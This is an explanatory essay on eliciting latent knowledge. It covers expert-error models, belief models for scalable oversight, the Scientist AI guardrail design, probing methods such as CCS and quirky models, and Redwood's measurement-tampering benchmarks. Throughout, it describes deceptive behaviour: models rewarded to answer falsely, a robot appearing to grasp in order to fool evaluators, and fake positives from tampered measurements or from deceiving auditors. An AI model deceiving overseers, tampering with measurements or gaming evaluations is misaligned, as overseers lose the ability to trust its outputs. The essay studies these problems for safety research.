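The last factor is a model of the expert. Suppose radiologists write "no disease" on every scan with a certain atypical pattern, whether or not the patient is ill. The factor is then the same for ill and healthy patients, so the report doesn't change the probability of disease. Knowing how experts err can stop a wrong label from misleading the model, but the right answer has to come from other evidence.

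### Several raters and one hidden answer

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives the classic method for estimating experts' error rates without an answer key. In its setting, several clinicians assess the same patients and disagree, and nobody knows who is right. The method starts with a guess at each patient's true condition, such as the majority view. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each clinician makes each kind of mistake, then improves the guesses using those error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It assumes that, once a patient's true condition is fixed, one clinician's mistakes give no information about another's.

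Three raters answering yes-or-no questions are enough to show why this works. Suppose "yes" is correct half the time, the raters are right in 90%, 80% and 70% of cases, and their errors are independent and equally common in both directions. Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and multiply two raters' answers on each case. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. A rater's average product with the truth is 2 × accuracy − 1, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three raters. With independent errors, the average product for any pair is these two numbers multiplied together:

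- Raters 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Raters 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Raters 2 and 3: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

An analyst who has only the answers can measure 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, then work backwards. For rater 1:

average product with the truth = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

This corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two raters. Taking the negative square root instead gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% and reverses every inferred answer. The raters' answers are consistent with both solutions, so the analyst has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

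The accuracies then determine how to combine the answers. If all three raters say "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is 98.8%. If rater 1 says "no" and the other two say "yes", that probability is 51%, so the two weaker raters barely outweigh the best one.

Now suppose all three raters learned from the same textbook, which gives the right answer in 90% of cases. Their answers depend on the truth only through the textbook, whose answer they reproduce 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. The average products are still 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, because the calculation is the same with the textbook's answer in place of the truth. Each pattern of answers is as common in one situation as in the other, so collecting more cases can't distinguish them. The method recovers the textbook's answer and labels it as the truth.

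Rater 1 is right when the textbook is right and the rater follows it, or when the textbook is wrong and the rater fails to follow it. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| | According to the method | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rater 1 | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy of rater 2 | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy of rater 3 | 70% | 66% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 98.8% | 89.1% |

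Adding raters who use the same textbook makes the error in the last row worse. The method then assigns a probability near 100% to the textbook's answer, which is still right only 90% of the time.

A modest number of confirmed diagnoses would expose the problem. If the raters' errors were independent, all three would be wrong in 0.6% of cases. With the shared textbook, all three are wrong in 5.6%. Among 500 confirmed cases, the analyst would find about 28 unanimous mistakes instead of 3. But the confirmed cases must be representative. If a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients whose scans looked suspicious, it never checks the patients whom everyone missed.

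### Modelling what an evaluator believes

Dawid and Skene describe each clinician by a set of error rates. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a richer description that includes what the evaluator believes about each case. They aim to infer what evaluators value rather than what the facts are, but they too must learn from mistaken judgments.

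In one early experiment, human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary training would reinforce putting the hand in front of the ball. If the developers knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could attribute the approval to grasping instead.

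A belief model, as Lang and Forré define it, has four parts:

- the features of the AI's behaviour that matter to the evaluator
- the actual strength of each feature in everything the AI might do
- the strength that the evaluator believes each feature has, given what the evaluator observes
- the set of weights that the evaluator might place on the features

The evaluator's feedback and the true value of the behaviour use the same weights but different strengths:

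feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × weight)

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight)

The task is to infer the weights, or at least the true values, from the feedback and the belief model. Ambiguity remains if some change to the weights would alter the true value of something the AI might do without changing any of the feedback.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who evaluates code. One snippet is valid but contains a security vulnerability that the evaluator overlooks. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any other snippet, the feedback is compatible with any weight the evaluator might place on vulnerabilities. A learner could even conclude that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities.

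Adding a snippet with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator scores ordinary valid code at 3 and the visibly vulnerable snippet at −2. A vulnerability must then have a weight of −5. The learner can correct the first snippet's score from 3 to −2, although the evaluator still thinks that snippet is safe.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed to be present. Evaluators may therefore misread many cases as long as they recognise each kind of problem somewhere. Knowing something about the weight an evaluator gives each feature can also make up for missing combinations. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories with four relevant features. The learner can find all four weights from three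 well-chosen stories if it knows that the child's weight on scariness is the exact opposite of the weight on moral lessons.

These results assume that somebody already knows the belief model, including the actual features of each behaviour. For the code, that means knowing where the overlooked vulnerability is. Lang and Forré recognise that nobody could specify a real evaluator's beliefs exactly, so they introduce belief model covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows, even if it uses different features. If a model covers the evaluator's real belief model and leaves no ambiguity, any weights that fit the feedback give the true values.

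A covering model need not be exact, but it is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. A very flexible one may therefore fit the feedback without narrowing down what explains it.

Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a very capable AI model's activations. The AI's activations on a full record of the behaviour would represent the actual features. The activations of a second version, adjusted to understand only what the evaluator understands, would represent the believed features. Developers would use the second version's activations to fit weights that predict the evaluator's feedback, then apply those weights to the original AI's activations. To get the second version, they might prompt the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tune it, or use a less capable copy saved earlier in training.

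Lang and Forré call this adjustment the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt might change what the AI writes without changing what its activations represent. The proposal also needs a linear translation from the activations to human features, which rules out a severe ontology mismatch. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how closely any existing AI meets these conditions.

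### Data that separates facts from claims

The Scientist AI is a more ambitious attempt to infer facts from reports. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal created by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the theory. At the centre is a neural network, called the Predictor, that estimates the probability that a statement y is true in a context x:

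Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Here D is the training data and P₀ is a prior, a set of starting probabilities that could, for example, favour theories with short descriptions. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the prior and the data. This predictor answers questions itself, without the separate reporter used in the SmartVault.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior and the effects of its answers do not influence what it answers. The definition of honesty used so far instead compares an answer with the model's own world model.

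Before training, a process called contextualisation turns every piece of raw data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act is a record that somebody said or wrote something, along with the source, place of publication and time.

| Raw material | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A blood analyser's reading | The analyser gave this reading | Factual observation |
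| A radiologist's note, "no disease" | Radiologist A wrote "no disease" on 3 March | Communication act |
| Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth | Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth | Communication act |
| "Hello!" | Somebody said "Hello!" | Communication act |

Contextualised data treats any doubtful claim, including a scientific theory put forward in a paper, as a communication act, and the truth of the claim as a latent variable. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, illustrate the benefit by imagining an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to assert that the Earth is flat. A model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people who write such things, without necessarily becoming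 more likely to agree with them.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. If the record is a claim that X, the Explainer must propose "X is true" and can also propose other explanations, such as that the author has a motive for lying. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether a claim is true even on subjects where the data contain no verified answers.

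For example, suppose the Predictor gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. It estimates that radiologist A writes "no disease" for 20% of patients who have it and 95% of those who don't. The predicted chance of a "no disease" note is then:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.725

If the note reads "no disease", Bayes' rule lowers the chance of disease to about 8%. Training also adjusts the Predictor to give such a note a higher probability. This could lower its estimate of how common the disease is in patients like this one, or raise its estimate of how often radiologist A misses the disease. Either change would improve the prediction, so determining which is right requires other data.

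After training, a user can ask about the factual statement "The patient has the disease" as well as about what a radiologist would write. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio contrasted this with ordinary language models, which at best give what some person would say.

### Why factual explanations might win

Writing "X is true" in a different format doesn't ensure that the model uses the phrase to mean that X is true. The case for expecting the model to do so depends on two assumptions, which Bengio and colleagues describe as empirical premises that developers would have to validate.

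Assumption 4.10, called factual latent dominance, is that with enough data, the theories that best explain the records will usually give a central role to facts about the world, not only to facts about what people say. People's beliefs generally have causes in the world, so a theory that includes those causes should predict their statements better. One fact can also explain many statements. The fact that a compound is poisonous explains warnings in several languages, hospital reports and the results of animal tests, whereas a theory made only of statements must explain each separately. Facts also constrain one another. If two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be accurate, but their claims can't both be true.

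Assumption 4.11 states that, with enough contextualised data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the evidence warrants it. If a question could mean two things, the Predictor's uncertainty should reflect this. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by citing the skill of existing language models and an argument they call semantic anchoring. The words that name a latent fact also appear in claims, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A hidden meaning that differed from the ordinary one would have to fit all of these, so it should be harder to describe and compress the data less well.

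But a shared opinion can also explain many statements at once. In the textbook example, the textbook's answer predicts the raters' answers better than the truth does, and once you know the textbook's answer, knowing the truth doesn't improve the prediction. In a Predictor, "X is true" could therefore mean something close to "experts agree that X". Expert opinion is usually consistent across paraphrases and translations, so this meaning would pass many of the tests that anchoring relies on.

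The design has an advantage over ordinary training because the Explainer can propose "radiologists believe that X" as a separate statement, so the Predictor doesn't have to use "X is true" to represent their opinion. Verified facts also penalise the Predictor for treating expert opinion as truth wherever that opinion disagrees with measurement. But the Predictor might learn to use measurements where they exist and expert opinion everywhere else. This rule could be short, and it would make no errors on the verified facts.

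A good Scientist AI would also contain much of a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor close to its target would retain the information needed to predict the next word of a text, as today's language models do. It has to be good at predicting what people say because communication acts make up most of its data. The design adds a reason to represent the truth of each claim separately, but it doesn't guarantee that the separate representation has the right meaning.

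Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests of the two assumptions. Developers could inspect the Explainer's proposals and compare answers to "X is true" with answers to "somebody said X". They could also check that answers survive paraphrase and translation, and that the Predictor doesn't accept contradictory claims. The most relevant test for ELK would ask for answers in the factual form ("X is true") about kinds of statement that appear in the training data mostly as claims ("somebody said X").

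The paper reports no experiments and specifies what contextualisation must do without giving a complete algorithm. In their March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues described the project as under way, with an empirical evaluation of each component. Bengio and colleagues don't intend to build the Predictor from an existing language model, but suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualised data could provide early evidence about honesty and accuracy.

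The choice of verified facts could undermine even a prototype. The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested starting with a scrappy version that used facts 99.9% of people agree with, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. Facts chosen for being uncontroversial would never contradict the consensus, so training on them would not teach a model to distinguish what is true from what nearly everyone believes.

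### Testing the design on a shared bias

The atypical disease whose scans every radiologist labels healthy is a useful test case. Suppose the Predictor understands the word "disease" correctly and is initially undecided between two theories: every patient with the atypical pattern has the disease, or none does. If the pattern is harmless, radiologists will certainly label these scans healthy. If it marks the disease, they will label them healthy only when they all share a mistaken belief, and the Predictor gives that a 1 in 1,000 chance.

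The labels then favour "harmless" by 1,000 to 1. Fifty labels count no more than five, because one shared belief would explain them all.

Suppose a laboratory analyser tests three of these patients. It gives a positive result for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, so each positive result favours "disease" by 18 to 1. Three positive results favour it by 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832 to 1. This outweighs all the labels, and combining the two gives odds of about 5.8 to 1, or a probability of 85%, that the pattern marks the disease.

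This works only because the Predictor allows for a shared mistake. If it instead treated each label as independently right 90% of the time, fifty "healthy" labels would favour "harmless" by 9⁵⁰ to 1, and it would take about 38 positive tests to restore even odds.

The measurements have to depend on the disease and not on the radiologists' opinion of it. An analyser's reading or a recorded date of death would qualify. A biopsy report is less straightforward because it contains a pathologist's interpretation, which contextualisation would normally record as a communication act. If pathologists learned the same mistaken rule as radiologists, their reports wouldn't expose it. The hospital would also have to test some patients whom nobody suspected of being ill.

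Without such measurements, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "harmless", so the Predictor would give a patient with the pattern a 99.9% chance of being healthy. That answer is honest by Bengio and colleagues' definition, since it matches the posterior, but it repeats the radiologists' mistake. Inferring the causes of reports doesn't help if the true cause and the shared belief predict the same reports.

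Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the only data on what people want, psychology, history and society are usually things people have said, which often conflict. The design requires the Predictor to give each claim a probability, but this doesn't supply the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues recommend uncertainty or abstention when the data only weakly determine what a factual statement means.

Verified facts from other subjects could at least make the Predictor's estimates more cautious. If it learned that experts share a mistake of this kind 1 time in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, it would estimate a 9% chance that the patient has the disease instead of 0.1%. A doctor might order a test at 9%, but the Predictor still couldn't identify which of the experts' shared beliefs were wrong.

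Unverified sources can also help if they don't depend on the shared belief. Suppose an analyst has the three raters who follow a textbook and adds two sources that reflect patients' real condition, such as sick-leave and pharmacy records, each right 80% of the time with independent errors. One of these sources alone would look like another mediocre rater. With both, the analyst can detect a discrepancy, because the average product of the two new sources' answers is 0.36, when it would be about 0.23 if all five sources tracked the same answer.

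The analyst can infer that there are two hidden answers and that they agree in 90% of cases, but the numbers don't show which one is the disease and which is the textbook's opinion. To find out, the analyst needs a verified case or some understanding of what sick leave and pharmacies are for. A system that reads natural language might have that understanding, so the Scientist AI could improve on Dawid and Skene's method here.

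### Safety without a full solution

In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that safety doesn't require solving ELK, which he doesn't claim the Scientist AI does. The talk treats the Predictor as a classifier with three answers: "true" for probabilities close to 1, "false" for those close to 0, and "unknown" for everything between. Bengio argued that, with enough data and computation, people could trust its "true" and "false" answers, and that at worst it would fail to reveal some of its latent knowledge.

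This would be enough for a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's proposed actions. The guardrail would block an action unless it was confident that the chance of harm was low, so withheld knowledge would lead to unnecessary caution rather than disaster. Future harm is uncertain, but a statement such as "the probability of harm, given the data, is below 1%" is either true or false. The Predictor could therefore classify statements about probabilities in the same way.

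The 2026 paper defines this precisely as a property called epistemic caution. For a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask.

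The guarantee compares the Predictor's answers with the posterior rather than with the truth. The Predictor repeats the experts' mistake when it gives the patient with the atypical pattern a 99.9% chance of being healthy, yet it fully satisfies epistemic caution. A guardrail could likewise approve a harmful drug if every expert wrongly believed it was safe and no measurement contradicted them. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm that results from honest mistakes caused by insufficient data, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

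Their main safety argument addresses a different threat, a Predictor that gives misleading answers in a coordinated way that leads to harm. To avoid rewarding this, training must never depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. The resulting theorem has the form:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that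 the theorem doesn't assume independence.

Errors learned from people are unlikely to be independent. If the Predictor adopts a common but false belief that some kind of remark is harmless, that belief could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but argue that nothing in training favours one that leads to harm. However, there is a reason for training to favour interpreting "X is true" as "experts agree that X", since expert agreement often predicts what people write better than the truth of X does. This interpretation would cause harm wherever experts wrongly agreed that something was safe.

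The paper also accepts that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. Requiring explanations in natural language makes the system easier to inspect, but the best account of the world may use concepts that people lack, a difficulty that imitative generalisation also faced. Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden goals would have to appear in the explanations or cause coordinated errors, which the theorem is meant to make unlikely. That reply concerns deliberate deception, and it is less reassuring about a fact that the network uses in its forecasts but can't put into words.

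Critics have doubted that the plan avoids the hard part of ELK, since it still has to connect the model's internal variables to human concepts. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises the wider concerns that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents.

When asked after the talk which part might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the latent variables might drift. Bengio had arguments that it wouldn't but couldn't completely rule it out, and proposed testing whether the variables mean what a normal language model would take them to mean. These tests could catch a Predictor that used words strangely, but they would be much less likely to catch one that used "true" to mean "what experts believe", because a normal language model also learned from what people write.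 To detect that, the tests would need questions that the experts get wrong and whose answers somebody has verified.

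## Searching a model's activations for what it takes to be true

The hospital's network represents hidden tumours even when it answers "no tumour", because its forecasts depend on them. Developers could therefore ignore the answer and search the network's activations for a representation of the tumour.

### How a probe works

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of activations, often several thousand, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number in one such list by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

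p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the text x, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers often take φ(x) from the last token of a statement. They collect statements they know to be true or false, then adjust θ and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the true ones and low probabilities to the false ones. The model's parameters don't change. The weights θ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call it a "truth direction" if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

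A probe can disagree with the model's output because it can be applied to earlier steps of the computation. A network might detect the atypical disease in its middle layers, then use its later layers to predict what a radiologist would write. A probe on the middle layers could then detect the disease. But if the network had learned to map the atypical pattern directly to "healthy", it might never represent the disease.

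A probe is also a very small reporter, and its few thousand weights can't contain a model of how people reason. It can therefore imitate people only if the network already computes what they would say. Language models probably do compute this, because they learn by predicting what people write. Choosing labels is then as difficult as before, because labels that include experts' mistakes favour the direction for expert opinion, while labels that are all correct may fit that direction and the direction for what the model takes to be true equally well.

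### Contrast-consistent search

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions form a contrast pair.
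2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
4. Find the weights that give the lowest loss on the pairs.

Without the third step, called normalisation, a probe could just detect the word "Yes". It would give every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version a probability of 0. These probabilities would be perfectly consistent, but they wouldn't depend on any facts about cats. Normalisation gives the two groups the same average, so the word no longer separates them.

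Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability that it gives to the "No" version. The loss for each question is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is lowest when one of the two probabilities is 0. The probe's answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

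| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction is "true". Analysts resolve the same ambiguity in Dawid and Skene's method by assuming that raters do better than chance. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. They also suggested using statements that join two claims with "and" to identify the "true" end without labels.

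"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model because it had already been trained on most of the datasets. On average, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to prompt wording as asking directly.

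One experiment tested something close to the problem of a biased output. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real question, hoping that the models would continue the pattern. Most of them didn't, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, when CCS used activations from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The evidence is also weakened by the fact that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. UnifiedQA may have given wrong answers because the format was unfamiliar, rather than because it was imitating errors.

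### Other features that pass the test

Google DeepMind researchers soon showed that the loss isn't specific to knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is:

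consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

This probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answers report the number of letters. A second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities, using a slightly corrected version of the loss. For any such probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and classifies questions by that property.

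The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can detect only properties that the activations encode in a suitable way, and training may find some of these more readily than others. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues has the same gap, because the outcome there also depends on which solutions the training procedure tends to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS, and two methods that only look for prominent differences between the activations, to see which properties they find in practice.

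In the first experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, all the unsupervised methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes now identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It then gave a randomly chosen view of the review as Alice's. The probes predicted Alice's view accurately and the content of the review poorly. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected, but showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

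A third experiment didn't state Alice's opinion in each prompt. Alice classified texts by topic and, as an anti-capitalist, always gave a wrong answer for texts about companies. Nearly half the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer on new texts about companies, while the other methods usually predicted the right topic. This result is harder to interpret because the contrast pairs ended with "Alice says" followed by a choice, so a probe that correctly classified the whole sentence as true or false would also predict Alice's wrong answer.

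Even the second experiment doesn't prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. Either way, the probes didn't recover the model's own information about the review.

The consistency requirement may contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data varies most, to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair. This reached 70.1% accuracy without the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies alone. CCS seems to work when truth is the most prominent difference left after normalisation, and to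 fail when something else is.

### Why the opinion experiment repeats the problem of biased experts

Alice corresponds to the radiologists. A radiologist who believes that a scan shows no tumour doesn't also believe that it shows one, so the radiologist's opinion passes the consistency test just as the truth does. More logical tests wouldn't help much, because a well-informed expert's beliefs are usually consistent with each other, and a model that predicts experts well would represent them that way.

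Real experts are also a harder case than Alice, whose opinions had nothing to do with the reviews. In the hospital's dataset, the radiologists are right on 950 of 1,000 scans. A direction for their opinion and a direction for the disease would therefore split the scans into nearly the same groups, and a developer could easily mistake one for the other.

Burns argued elsewhere that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so developers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps predict internet text. The objection is plausible, but it does not establish how many of these beliefs a simple probe could find.

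*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters with similar activations and subtracting each cluster's own averages. If "Banana" prompts fall into one cluster and "Shed" prompts into another, this removes the difference between them. The method suits distractions unrelated to the truth. But if the clusters corresponded to the radiologists' opinions, subtracting the cluster averages would also remove most of the difference between healthy and ill patients.

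A larger test gave little sign that better methods had solved the problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared CCS, PCA, few-shot prompting with labels the model generates itself, and probes trained on easy labelled questions. One task was to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, with a distracting feature, such as extra punctuation or a character's approval, added to one of them at random. Another used political claims, each with a factual rating and an unrelated political leaning. Most methods classified these claims by leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

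No method performed reliably across the tests. Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly. The failure of the probes trained on easy questions is the most informative for ELK, because those probes had correct labels. But the labels came from comparisons of numbers, which may have been too narrow a training set for identifying truth in a maths solution.

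### Models that make mistakes for Bob

A direct test of probing needs a model that has learned the right answer but predictably gives a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 such models, made by fine-tuning eight base models on each of twelve datasets. These quirky models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" appears.

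In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The model rejects 68 as the answer to 23 + 45 and accepts 78. In another dataset, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words such as "not" and "never".

The researchers trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

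They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts each probe recovered, using the formula from the weak-to-strong experiments with AUROC in place of accuracy. The floor, 0.53 on average, came from a probe that had learned Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling, 0.89, came from a probe that had learned correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, an ordinary supervised probe that used both halves of each contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85.

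A harder test used probes trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. Recovery tended to increase with the base model's capability.

Probes on middle layers usually still gave the right answer in Bob's contexts, but probes on later layers sometimes gave whatever answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best probe's improvement over chance on Alice's validation questions. For example, if the best AUROC were 0.90, they would pick the first layer that reached 0.88. Developers can apply this rule without any labels from Bob's contexts.

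CCS did less well, recovering 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones. Training it on all the questions reduced this to 15%. Including questions nobody can label made CCS worse, even though the ability to learn from them was supposed to be its main advantage. CCS was also fragile when the researchers mixed many prompt wordings. On one model, its recovery fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

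A separate method flagged answers that developers shouldn't trust, without trying to recover the right ones. It recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was for a new question. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although it was fitted without any of Bob's questions. This is a simple version of the anomaly detection that the Alignment Research Center hopes to give a firmer theoretical basis.

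These are the strongest results in favour of probing, but the developers' task is easier in the experiment than it would be in the hospital. Alice's training examples include correctly labelled questions that Bob would get wrong, so a probe that had learned Bob's rule would have scored badly on them. The labels therefore ruled out the biased opinion, leaving open whether the probe would follow the truth or the model's output. In the hospital, nobody has correct labels for the scans that radiologists misread.

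The quirky models also learned to answer truthfully in half their contexts. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth but fails only on questions people can't check. Such a model, for example a network that had become a human simulator in every context, would never have had a truthful "Alice" mode, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would work on it.

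*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that had learned, through rewards, to give the true answer in some contexts and the opposite in deceptive ones. A probe fitted only where the truth and the rewarded answer coincided had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in the deceptive contexts, so it was almost perfectly wrong. A probe fitted on a mixture of both kinds of context scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore contained the information, but the first probe's training data didn't distinguish the truth from the rewarded answer. The mixed training set needs correct labels from deceptive contexts, which developers wouldn't normally have.

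### Detecting tampered measurements

The SmartVault has a similar structure, with camera footage in place of Bob's answers. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned it into a set of experiments in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). A model predicts several measurements of an outcome, which may all be wrong together. The task is to tell whether the measurements are favourable because the outcome is good (a "real positive") or because something has interfered with them (a "fake positive").

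One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a vault is a list that contains a diamond, and other lines of code act as a protector and a robber. The program then measures three things: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, earlier code fixes the shininess and description measurements at their usual values, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

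The other datasets cover rules for rewriting texts, programs that may pass every test but still be wrong, and stories about an AI that must earn a profit and may deceive its auditors. Each has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes don't. Developers have no correct labels for the untrusted set. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one.

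Several of the techniques train a probe on the activations of a model that has learned to predict the measurements. The simplest trains the probe on the trusted set, which works only if the probe generalises. Another trains the probe to detect tampering. If the three measurements disagree, an attempt to fake them has probably failed, so the probe learns to distinguish those cases from trusted ones and may then recognise successful attempts too.

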